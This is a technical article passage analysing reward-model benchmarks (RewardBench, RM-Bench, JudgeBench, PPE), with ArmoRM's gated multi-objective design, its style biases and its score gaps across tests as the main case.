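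The scaling factor matters because ArmoRM's scores are close together. In the example above, B beat A by 0.225, which would give B only a 56% chance of winning under the unscaled formula. The factor starts at 100, so a gap of 0.01 gives a 73% chance. Training adjusts only this factor and the gate, and took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

The loss does not tie the weights to the names of the objectives. Training gives the gate whatever weights best predict the preferred response, and these can be odd. In their blog post, Wang and colleagues demonstrate the model on a random HelpSteer example, in which the prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful" and the response lists nine words. The heads' predictions, converted back to the human rating scale, were close to the annotators' ratings: 2.8 for helpfulness, 2.9 for correctness and 3.5 for coherence, compared with 3, 3 and 4.

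The weights were harder to explain. After the length adjustment, code complexity had the largest weight, 0.199, although the prompt had nothing to do with code. Verbosity was next in magnitude at −0.109, followed by UltraFeedback's instruction following at 0.079.

This is only one example, and a large weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect on rankings. Still, one aim of the design was to let people check whether a reward model weighs criteria as they would. An objective is named after the ratings that trained its head, but the head may measure something else on other kinds of prompts, so someone who reads "code complexity" here learns little about why the response got its score.

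### Why the gate is one linear scorer per prompt

Each head is a linear function of the backbone's features, and the length penalty subtracts one linear function from another. Write $v_i = w_i - \lambda_i w_{\text{verbose}}$ for the weights of head $i$ after the penalty. The final score is then

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(v_i \cdot f(x,y)\big) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, v_i\Big) \cdot f(x,y) = u(x) \cdot f(x,y)$$

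The 19 heads, the penalty and the gate reduce to a single vector $u(x)$ of 4,096 weights on the response's features, and these weights depend only on the prompt. An ordinary reward model with one head also uses a single vector of weights, but it is the same for every prompt.

The gate therefore adds flexibility across prompts but none between two responses to the same prompt. For responses A and B, the difference in score is

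$$R(x,A) - R(x,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i'(x,A) - r_i'(x,B)\big)$$

Because the gate's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the difference between the final scores of two responses to the same prompt is a weighted average of their differences on the separate heads, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of those differences. If no head separates a valid proof from an invalid one by more than 0.01, the final scores will not differ by more than 0.01. If every adjusted head scores the invalid proof higher, its final score will also be higher, whatever the gate's weights are.

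The heads can all miss a mistake for different reasons. The mistake may barely change the backbone's features, as when one wrong sign in a long derivation leaves the text almost the same. In that case no new head or gate will help, and the fix is a better backbone or a scorer that works through the problem. Or the mistake may change the features in a way that no head measures, since 19 heads cover at most 19 of the 4,096 independent directions in which the features can vary. A new head trained on the right labels could fix this.

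The derivation does not show how often either problem occurs. The features come from a large non-linear network, and a linear function of good features can separate correct and incorrect answers very well. The derivation also applies only to gates that use the prompt alone, and some designs from 2025 and 2026 set weights for parts of the response as well.

### What RewardBench contains

RewardBench was the main public test of reward models in mid-2024. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled it from existing datasets and some new material. Its scores are pairwise accuracies.

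| Category | Pairs | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answer from a stronger model, or one with a much higher rating | Answer from a weaker model, or one with a low rating |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answer that follows the prompt | Often a well-written answer to a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request, or an answer to a harmless one that sounds harmful | Harmful answer, or needless refusal |
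| Reasoning | 1,431 | Reference solution to a mathematics problem, or a working program | Incorrect solution by a language model, or a program with a bug |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Response that people preferred in older datasets | Response that people rejected |

The overall score averages the five categories, with Prior Sets at half weight because its labels are noisier and its tasks less clearly defined. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs count for as much as the 984 programming pairs, which cover six languages with 164 pairs each. Lambert and colleagues tried to keep the better responses about as long as the worse ones or shorter, so that a preference for length would not improve a model's score.

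Wang and colleagues report these results. The model in the second row uses the same 19 heads and length penalty but learns one fixed set of weights for all prompts. They added this comparison in the version of the paper published in November 2024.

| Scorer | Overall | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Chat | Safety | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's own reward model | 83.6 | 86.4 | 65.1 | 99.4 | 87.8 | 74.9 |
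| ArmoRM with fixed weights | 84.9 | 92.5 | 62.3 | 99.4 | 90.2 | 75.3 |
| ArmoRM with the gate | 89.0 | 97.3 | 76.8 | 96.9 | 92.2 | 74.3 |
| NVIDIA's 340B reward model | 89.3 | 93.7 | 87.1 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 84.2 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 | 87.2 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 83.3 | 84.9 | 70.4 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 72.6 |

ArmoRM scored within 0.3 points of a model more than 40 times its size, partly because the comparison included the Prior Sets category. Without that category, ArmoRM scores 90.8, compared with NVIDIA's figure of 92.0 from the previous section. Prior Sets includes test data from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and from SHP, a Stanford dataset of human preferences. ArmoRM's gate was trained on other data from both collections.

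Chat Hard was ArmoRM's weakest category apart from Prior Sets, and the 340B model scored more than ten points higher on it. Within Chat Hard, Lambert and colleagues report that ArmoRM was right on 93.0% of ordinary pairs from LLMBar, a test of instruction following, but only 66.0% to 77.2% on LLMBar's four adversarial sets. Many of the adversarial pairs contain two answers in a similar style, one of which answers a different question.

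A scorer has to compare the response closely with the prompt to get these pairs right, as in the equation example in the first section. ArmoRM still did far better on them than most reward models of the time. Starling-RM-34B, a larger model, judged only 31.3% of the pairs in the biggest adversarial set correctly.

### How much the reasoning score shows

A Reasoning score of 97.3% looked like strong evidence that a scorer could judge mathematics and code without writing out any reasoning. The category's two halves test rather different things but count equally, so the score on each must be at least 94.6%.

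In the mathematics half, the better response is a reference solution written by a person and the worse one comes from a language model. A scorer could often choose correctly by recognizing the reference solutions' style. Lambert and colleagues warned that the formats in the reasoning section might contain such misleading cues.

ArmoRM also had an advantage here. RewardBench took its incorrect solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's 2023 dataset of step-by-step mathematics solutions, and the gate's training data included 80,000 PRM-Phase-2 pairs from the same research project. Even if none of the test pairs appeared in training, the gate could learn to recognize that kind of prompt and apply the weights that worked best on similar pairs.

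Style explains much less of the result on the programming half, where the working and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens. ArmoRM scored at least 94.6% on such pairs, so its features do change in a useful way when a short function has a bug. The limit derived above was evidently not a serious obstacle on these programs.

However, the programs are short solutions to well-known exercises, and versions of them had been public since 2021. The backbone may have seen correct solutions during its original training, in which case a bug would stand out as an unusual token. A long, new program with a logic error would not give this signal.

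ArmoRM scored below 97.3 on harder tests published in October 2024, in which the two responses came from the same model and were much more alike in style.

### What the gate contributed

The comparison with fixed weights is the best evidence of the gate's effect. Both versions use the same features, heads and length penalty, and the gate adds 4.1 points overall. It adds 14.5 points on Chat Hard, or about 66 more pairs out of 456, and 4.8 on Reasoning. It lowers the Chat score by 2.5 points, or about nine pairs.

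Wang and colleagues justified the gate mainly on safety grounds, but the Safety score rose only two points, from 90.2 to 92.2, so fixed weights were already handling those prompts fairly well. They attribute the larger gains on Chat Hard and Reasoning to the gate's ability to deal with complex and nuanced cases. This explanation fits the results, but they did not examine which weights changed on those prompts.

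The table also shows that the gate accounts for only part of the improvement over the backbone's own reward model. On Reasoning, the score rose from 86.4 to 92.5 with fixed weights and then to 97.3 with the gate, so more than half of the gain came without prompt-dependent weights.

The backbone's own reward model and the fixed-weight version are both single linear scorers on the same frozen features, so the 6.1-point gain must come from different weights on those features. The features already contained information that the original training had missed. It is less clear which change led to the better weights, because the fixed-weight version used new ratings, a length penalty and new comparisons, including the 80,000 mathematics pairs.

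Several experiments would have separated these causes, and the paper has none of them:

- It does not compare the gate with equal weights on all 19 heads. Fixed weights learned from a million comparisons are a stronger rival, but equal weights would show how much the heads achieve without any preference training.
- It does not test the model without the length penalty, so nobody can tell whether the penalty helped or hurt on mathematics.
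- It does not retrain a single ordinary head on the same ten datasets. If that had also scored 92.5 on Reasoning, the separate objectives would have added nothing there except names.
- It does not remove the PRM-Phase-2 pairs from the gate's training, which would show how much of the Reasoning score depended on familiar material.

The gate also has about 6.3 million adjustable parameters, compared with 19 fixed weights. That gives it ample capacity to identify a prompt's source dataset and apply weights suited to it. On prompts like its training data, this works as well as determining which criteria matter, but it may not on new kinds of prompts.

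### A cheap substitute for GPT-4

By mid-2024, developers often paid to have GPT-4 compare responses, to create training data and to grade chat models. ArmoRM beat GPT-4 Turbo by 4.8 points overall on RewardBench and by 10.4 on Reasoning, and it needs only one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model for each response. Wang and colleagues concluded that it could be "a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many annotation jobs". In an earlier blog post, they had also suggested using it as the judge for chat benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

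Lambert and colleagues also found that the best reward models with a scoring head did better on RewardBench than the best language models acting as judges. At the time, these results made it reasonable to think that specialized preference training mattered more for judging than general ability or written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the published paper, however, that their conclusion rested on one benchmark and that they had tested only English and one size of model. GPT-4 had rated the 240,000 UltraFeedback examples that trained five of ArmoRM's heads. Where GPT-4's ratings of reasoning were wrong, those heads learned to reproduce the errors. A model trained on GPT-4's ratings can still outperform GPT-4 on a particular test, especially after training on extra data.

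### Social bias in ArmoRM

ArmoRM remained popular after newer models had overtaken it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, counted about 42,000 downloads in 30 days that July, the second-highest figure among the dedicated reward models they considered. They examined ArmoRM and four others for social bias.

On WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work, ArmoRM preferred the female version to the male one in about 51% of pairs, the most even result of the five models. On StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text, it preferred the stereotype about 67% of the time for gender, more often than any of the other four, and 61% of the time for professions. For race, it slightly favoured the anti-stereotypical continuation.

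A developer who ran only WinoGender would have concluded that ArmoRM had no gender bias. None of ArmoRM's 19 objectives deals specifically with stereotypes, so no separate score would show the problem.

The even result on WinoGender also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, ArmoRM's preference for the female version fell from 51% to 41%. On StereoSet, ArmoRM still preferred gender stereotypes after a similar change.

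## Whether a correctness score tracks correctness: RM-Bench, October 2024

A scorer could do well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs just by recognizing the style of the human-written solutions. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that removes most of this cue. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response to every prompt except the harmful ones, and each response comes in three styles. The paper evaluated nearly 40 reward models and, for one multi-objective model, examined the correctness score separately from the total.

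### Right and wrong answers from one model

For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled GPT-4o several times on each problem and kept one right and one wrong attempt. They checked the mathematics against known answers and the code with unit tests. They dropped any problem that did not yield both, so each remaining problem is one that a strong model of the time sometimes got wrong.

In one coding prompt, the task is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong program calls Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 14. The longer versions of the wrong answer also include the false claim that the built-in function meets the requirement. Catching the error requires knowing how the built-in function rounds halves.

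For chat, GPT-4o wrote a factual answer and then, guided by 23 worked examples, inserted an error into it. Human annotators checked both versions.

The safety domain has two parts. In 157 cases the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless (for example, a question about killing an enemy in a video game), and the wrong response is a refusal. In the other 284 the prompt is harmful and the right response is a refusal. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers, so these 284 pairs are the only ones whose two responses come from different models.

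The Markdown versions are GPT-4o's original responses, which use this simple formatting language for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make plain detailed versions, and summarized those to make concise ones.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | Average tokens in right responses: concise, detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | AlpacaEval | 40, 351, 423 |
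| Safety | 441 | XSTest and two other sets | 25, 172, 385 |
| Mathematics | 529 | MATH | 319, 500, 720 |
| Code | 228 | HumanEvalPack | 503, 628, 664 |

The RM-Bench paper's table lists 129 chat prompts, but its text gives 183, and its chat results fit only 183. Later results fit 129, so chat scores from 2024 and from later papers may not cover the same prompts.

### Nine comparisons per prompt

With three right and three wrong responses, each prompt yields nine comparisons, or 11,943 for the 1,327 prompts in the table. Liu and colleagues sort them by which response has the more elaborate style:

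| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Number the styles 1 to 3, and let $A_{ij}$ be the share of prompts on which the right response in style $i$ outscores the wrong response in style $j$. The three accuracies are

$$\text{Easy} = \frac{A_{21} + A_{31} + A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{A_{11} + A_{22} + A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{A_{12} + A_{13} + A_{23}}{3}$$

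The overall score weights the four domains equally, so the 228 code prompts count for as much as the 529 in mathematics. Random guessing gives 50% at every difficulty level. A scorer that looked only at style and always preferred the more elaborate response would get 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, so it would also average about 50%.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

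| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Right: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the second response with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

Changing the key word lowered the score by 0.01 points, and adding an empty clause raised it by 0.19. The right answer therefore scores slightly higher than the wrong one when their styles match, but lower than the longer wrong answer. The example is not ideal, because the cat does become entangled with the atom in the usual quantum description, and a physicist might not call the second response wrong. Still, the change of word affected the score much less than the added length did.

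The three accuracies also help to separate resistance to style from knowledge of what is correct. Suppose that being right adds $c$ to a response's score and having the more elaborate style adds $s$. The right response then leads by

$$\text{Easy: } c + s, \qquad \text{Normal: } c, \qquad \text{Hard: } c - s$$

If $c$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5, the right response scores 0.3 lower than the wrong one in hard pairs. If $s$ falls to 0.1, the right response scores 0.1 higher, even though the scorer is no better at identifying right answers. Real scores vary from prompt to prompt, so accuracies change gradually, but the pattern is the same. Reducing the effect of style on scores raises hard accuracy, lowers easy accuracy and leaves normal accuracy about the same. A scorer that gets better at identifying right answers should improve at all three levels.

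### The multi-objective models' results

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which returns one score, had the best overall result on RM-Bench in 2024. Two multi-objective models came close: NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which scores five attributes, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which predicts an average and a spread for its scores instead of single values.

| Model | Overall | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
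|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 71.2 | 87.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 54.1 | 71.2 | 93.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 69.5 | 95.7 |

The three models scored almost the same overall. On hard pairs, the multi-objective models led Skywork by 9.5 and 6.4 points. They trailed it by 8.0 and 5.0 points on easy pairs, and by 3.3 and 1.5 on normal pairs. A weaker preference for elaborate style would produce this pattern, which is no evidence of better knowledge.

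The results for reasoning show the same trade. InternLM2-7B, another single-score model, is included here because it had the best mathematics result.

| Model | Mathematics: easy | Normal | Hard | Code: easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.0 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 79.0 | 64.4 | 42.0 | 69.7 | 55.7 | 37.0 |
| Skywork 8B | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
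| InternLM2-7B | 75.5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 76.3 | 50.0 | 22.8 |

Skywork picked the right answer in 28.4% of hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% of hard code pairs, so a policy trained on it could learn to give well-presented wrong answers. The multi-objective models scored higher but were still below chance. When both answers had the same style, Nemotron was less accurate than Skywork on mathematics. It was 3.7 points more accurate on code, but it had about 40 times as many parameters.

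InternLM2-7B, which gives one score and has only 7 billion parameters, was much better than the other models at mathematics but did no better than chance on normal code pairs. A single-score model can therefore learn to judge one kind of reasoning fairly well without learning to judge another. The combination rule cannot explain this gap, which suggests that it comes from differences in training data or the backbone.

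A bias towards plainer answers can also produce high accuracy on hard pairs. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model tested as a scorer, showed this bias, with 69.4% accuracy on hard pairs but only 57.5% on easy ones. It averaged 52.3% on mathematics.

Developers can also reduce style bias in a single-score model by changing its training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that this raised the hard accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 42.4% to 52.6%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and normal accuracy rose slightly, from 70.6% to 71.2%. The gain on hard pairs is about as large as Nemotron's lead over Skywork.

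### ArmoRM and its own backbone

Liu and colleagues' tables omit ArmoRM but include FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the single-score model that supplied its frozen backbone. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a full set of RM-Bench results for ArmoRM. Since both models use the same features, comparing their results shows what ArmoRM's 19 heads, length penalty and gate changed.

| Test | Backbone's own reward model | ArmoRM | Change |
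|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 63.2 | 57.5 | −5.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 54.8 | 53.1 | −1.7 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.3 | 67.8 | +6.5 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 88.7 | 92.4 | +3.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 86.5 | 82.2 | −4.3 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 71.3 | 71.0 | −0.3 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 43.3 | 49.8 | +6.5 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 67.0 | 67.7 | +0.7 |

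ArmoRM made a large gain on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but on RM-Bench it was less accurate than the model it came from at judging mathematics and no more accurate at judging code. Its accuracy rose on hard pairs, fell on easy ones and stayed the same on normal ones. These results support the suspicion that much of the RewardBench gain came from familiar material or cues in the format.

ArmoRM's new ratings, length penalty or weights must have caused the drop in mathematics by discarding useful information, because the backbone's features did not change. A single linear head on the same features was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for ArmoRM. The table does not show which of the changes was responsible.

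The two columns come from different papers, which weakens the comparison. Chen and colleagues' figures for several other models, including Nemotron and URM, match the original figures exactly, so the tests were probably the same. Other papers report slightly higher scores for ArmoRM. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists it at 69.2% overall, with 80.4% on easy pairs, 71.5% on normal and 55.8% on hard. For a 70B model called INF-ORM, the same two later papers differ by 9.2 points on hard pairs. Gaps of a few points between papers therefore mean little, but all of these measurements put ArmoRM well below its RewardBench score.

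### Correctness plotted against verbosity

A total score cannot show whether an individual head works, because the other heads' scores affect it too. Liu and colleagues therefore looked directly at two of Nemotron's outputs, correctness and verbosity. They scored right and wrong responses in the concise style and the plain detailed style, then plotted each response with correctness on the horizontal axis and verbosity on the vertical axis.

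If the two heads measured what their names suggest, the four kinds of response would fall into four corners:

| | Low correctness score | High correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| **High verbosity score** | Wrong, detailed | Right, detailed |
| **Low verbosity score** | Wrong, concise | Right, concise |

The correctness scores of right and wrong responses were separated only in the safety domain, and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model has difficulty distinguishing correctness from other factors in mathematics and code.

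The separation in safety is weak evidence that the head measures accuracy, because one response in each safety pair is a refusal and the other is not, a difference visible without checking any facts. Even in safety, Nemotron was right on 97.5% of comparisons for harmful prompts but only 77.6% for harmless ones, where refusing was the wrong choice. Skywork was right on 98.3% and 93.1%, respectively.

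The overlap also does not show by itself that the correctness head misranks answers to the same prompt, because a plot of all responses together mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Suppose the right and wrong answers score 3.0 and 2.8 on one problem and 2.0 and 1.8 on another. The right answer scores higher on both problems, but the two groups still overlap because the wrong answer to the first problem outscores the right answer to the second. For best-of-N, only the order within each prompt matters. RM-Bench does not report how often the correctness head alone ranked the right answer first, which would have settled the question.

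However, two other facts support that reading. First, Nemotron's regression training ties its scores to a fixed scale, so right answers should score higher than wrong ones across prompts as well. Second, the total reward, which weights correctness most heavily, ranked only about 60% of normal mathematics and code pairs correctly. That figure should have been higher if the correctness head reliably spotted errors.

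The HelpSteer2 labels are a plausible explanation, since the correctness ratings nearly duplicated the helpfulness ratings and the dataset left out code prompts. The plot does not rule out the other explanation, that the backbone's features did not encode the errors. In either case, adding a separate correctness head did not provide the information needed to detect them.

### An unclear scoring rule

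Liu and colleagues write that they compared multi-objective models' reward vectors element by element, but they do not explain how they combined those comparisons into a single result. If the right response had to score higher on all five of Nemotron's attributes, a scorer guessing independently on each would succeed about 3% of the time, so the chance level would no longer be 50%. That rule would also require the right response to score higher on verbosity, which is not desirable.

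The example code in the *RM-Bench* repository, published by Tsinghua's THU-KEG group, takes a single number for each response. NVIDIA's models have their own script, so the researchers may have combined the five attributes into one score before comparing responses. The code also counts a tie as an error, which can lower the score of a judge that gives whole-number marks.

The 70B version of SteerLM, NVIDIA's earlier multi-objective reward model, scored 52.5% overall and 51.2% on safety. Chen and colleagues list it as the same model that scored 92.8% on RewardBench's safety category. A drop to near chance on recognizing refusals looks more like a fault in the scoring or input format than a real failure of judgement. Nemotron's 87.5% on safety gives no sign of such a fault, but the exact formula behind its total remains unclear.

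### From benchmark score to trained model

GPT-4o wrote most of the responses in RM-Bench, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a scorer can catch GPT-4o's errors. In the chat responses, GPT-4o inserted the errors on request. Another model's mistakes may be easier or harder to detect. The benchmark also tests only two style cues, length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues found that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that RM-Bench does not measure.

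A benchmark is most useful if reward models that do well on it also train better policies. To test this, the researchers took four single-score reward models, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and the four policies trained with them. They compared the reward models' RM-Bench accuracy with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 7% of the time if there were no real link. For RewardBench the correlation was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.51.

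A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, and the p-values are consistent with 12 data points, which would be four reward models on three kinds of task. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because they said most code answers share a format. That is reasonable, but choosing the measure by task gave them more ways to reach a favourable result. Since all four reward models return a single score, the experiment does not test whether separate scores help in training.

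A later experiment gives a reason for caution. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained single-score reward models on new human comparisons and used them to train the same 70B chat model. Arena Hard, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, gave these results:

| Reward model | RM-Bench: easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Trained policy on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
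| Trained on multilingual data | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| Trained on English data | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| Older NVIDIA 70B model | 92.2 | 76.8 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score trained the weakest of the three policies, though that policy still beat the starting model, at 62.4. The comparison is imperfect because each reward model came with its own training prompts, and a language model grading chat may itself favour longer, more formatted answers. But the experiment shows that resistance to style on RM-Bench need not lead to better results on a popular chat test. The multilingual and English models were almost equal on normal pairs, so the multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench came entirely from how it handled style.

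### RM-Bench scores since 2024

The 2024 results are far below what reward models can do now:

| Scorer | Year | Writes reasoning first? | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | No | 70.1 |
| Best RM-R1 model, 32B | 2025 | Yes | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model | 2025 | Yes | 85.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | No | 96.0 |
| F/S-RM 8B, answering at once | 2026 | No | 80.3 |
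| F/S-RM 8B, reasoning first | 2026 | Yes | 88.2 |
| Skill-RM | 2026 | Yes, with tools and checklists | 91.5 |

The F/S-RM figures come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested one model in both modes. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model choose which criteria to apply and which tools to run before giving its verdict.

However, the highest score belongs to a single-score model from July 2025 that writes no reasoning. It scored 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal and 93.5% on hard. Unlike the multi-objective models of 2024, it improved at every level. Its overall score of 96.0% is an average across four domains, so it must have scored at least 84% on both mathematics and code.

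It has the same number of parameters as the 2024 Skywork model and also uses a Llama 3.1 backbone, so most of the 26-point gain probably came from its training data. That data consisted of 26 million curated comparisons, plus others whose labels the developers had reversed. A model that gives a single score without written reasoning can therefore avoid the 2024 failures on RM-Bench.

Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the material, because the comparisons came from more than 40 public sources and RM-Bench takes its mathematics and code problems from older public datasets. The backbone also made a large difference. When trained only on the 26 million curated comparisons, the Llama 3.1 8B version scored 92.8% and the Qwen3 8B version scored 82.6%.

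## Judging hard problems with checkable answers: JudgeBench, October 2024

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models and LLM judges could pick the right answer to problems that a strong model sometimes got wrong. It came out in the same month as RM-Bench and used harder problems, including questions from mathematics and programming contests.

JudgeBench argues that a judge should first check whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. For example, if asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is wrong but better than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt to answer the question. Exactly one response in each JudgeBench pair is correct, so style should never decide the verdict.

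### Building the pairs

Like RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs, each JudgeBench pair contains a right and a wrong answer that GPT-4o gave to the same question. This way of building pairs works for any set of questions whose answers a program can check.

Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also struggle to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. Taking both responses from a single model also removes several shortcuts, since a weaker model's errors might be obvious, different models have recognizable styles, and judges tend to favour text from their own model. Length doesn't help either, because right and wrong responses average 562 and 561 tokens.

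GPT-4o gave both a right and a wrong answer to only 347 of 1,400 knowledge questions. An automatic checker can reject a correct answer because of its formatting, which would let a judge succeed by spotting the format error. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade every answer as well, and dropped any answer on which the two graders disagreed.

| Category | Pairs | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
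| Knowledge | 154 | MMLU-Pro | College-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects |
| Reasoning | 98 | LiveBench | Logic puzzles and similar problems |
| Mathematics | 56 | LiveBench | Competition problems |
| Coding | 42 | LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems |

The overall score counts all 350 pairs equally, so knowledge makes up 44% of it and coding 12%.

Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and found that judges' scores depend on which model wrote the answers. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs seem harder in general.

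### Reward models score 59% to 64%

The first five models in this table are leading reward models that Tan and colleagues tested, and each returns a single score. The last row is URM, one of the multi-objective models from the RM-Bench comparison. Its results come from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026).

| Reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
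| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 56.5 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 62.3 | 67.4 | 76.8 | 47.6 | 64.3 |

URM ties with the best single-score model overall, but it has the lowest coding score. Neither result means much, because the test is small. With $n$ pairs and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

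$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 7.7 points for 42 coding pairs at 50% accuracy. URM got 20 pairs right and four of the other models got 21, so the results can't distinguish these models from each other or rule out a true accuracy of 60%. For all 350 pairs, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and even the gap between 59.4% and 64.3% could be due to chance.

Four models each got exactly 21 coding pairs right, which is odd because a scorer guessing at random would do so only about 12% of the time. Tan and colleagues think the models were trained on similar public datasets, so the models may have made many of the same mistakes.

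Most of these models did best on mathematics, which doesn't fit well with the RM-Bench results. Skywork's 8B model was right on 76.8% of JudgeBench's mathematics pairs but on only 65.9% of RM-Bench's when the two answers had the same style. JudgeBench has only 56 mathematics pairs, so part of the difference may be luck.

A model can avoid the coding failures without writing any reasoning. Miao and colleagues trained ordinary single-score models on about 40,500 human comparisons, using three backbones. When the head read the last token's features, as usual, the model built on Phi-3.5-mini scored 52.4% on coding, the one on Qwen3-4B scored 61.9%, and the one on Qwen3-8B scored 69.0%. When the head read the average of all the tokens' features instead, the score rose to 81.0% for Qwen3-4B and 73.8% for Qwen3-8B but fell to 47.6% for Phi-3.5-mini.

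The training data were the same each time, so the differences between backbones suggest that the Qwen3 features contain more information about whether a program works. But Qwen3 came out in 2025, and its pretraining data may have included some of these contest problems. The four Qwen3 models also did no better than URM overall, with scores from 62.3% to 64.0%, because they did worse on knowledge and mostly worse on logic puzzles.

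### ArmoRM on JudgeBench and PPE

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a JudgeBench score of 59.7% for ArmoRM, about the same as the weakest of the original five. The paper gives no scores by category. It may weight the four categories equally, because its 59.8% for GPT-4o matches the plain average of GPT-4o's category scores rather than the 56.6% that Tan and colleagues report.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, tested ArmoRM on the combined 620 GPT-4o and Claude pairs and found an accuracy of 55.8%. If both papers counted every pair equally, ArmoRM judged 209 of the 350 GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 137 of the 270 Claude pairs, or 51%.

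Results are similar on a second benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick and colleagues published in 2024. It has one part based on human preferences and another based on objective correctness, and the Skywork researchers report that ArmoRM scores 60.6% on both. Their own smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as ArmoRM, and returns a single score.

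| Scorer | RewardBench | JudgeBench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
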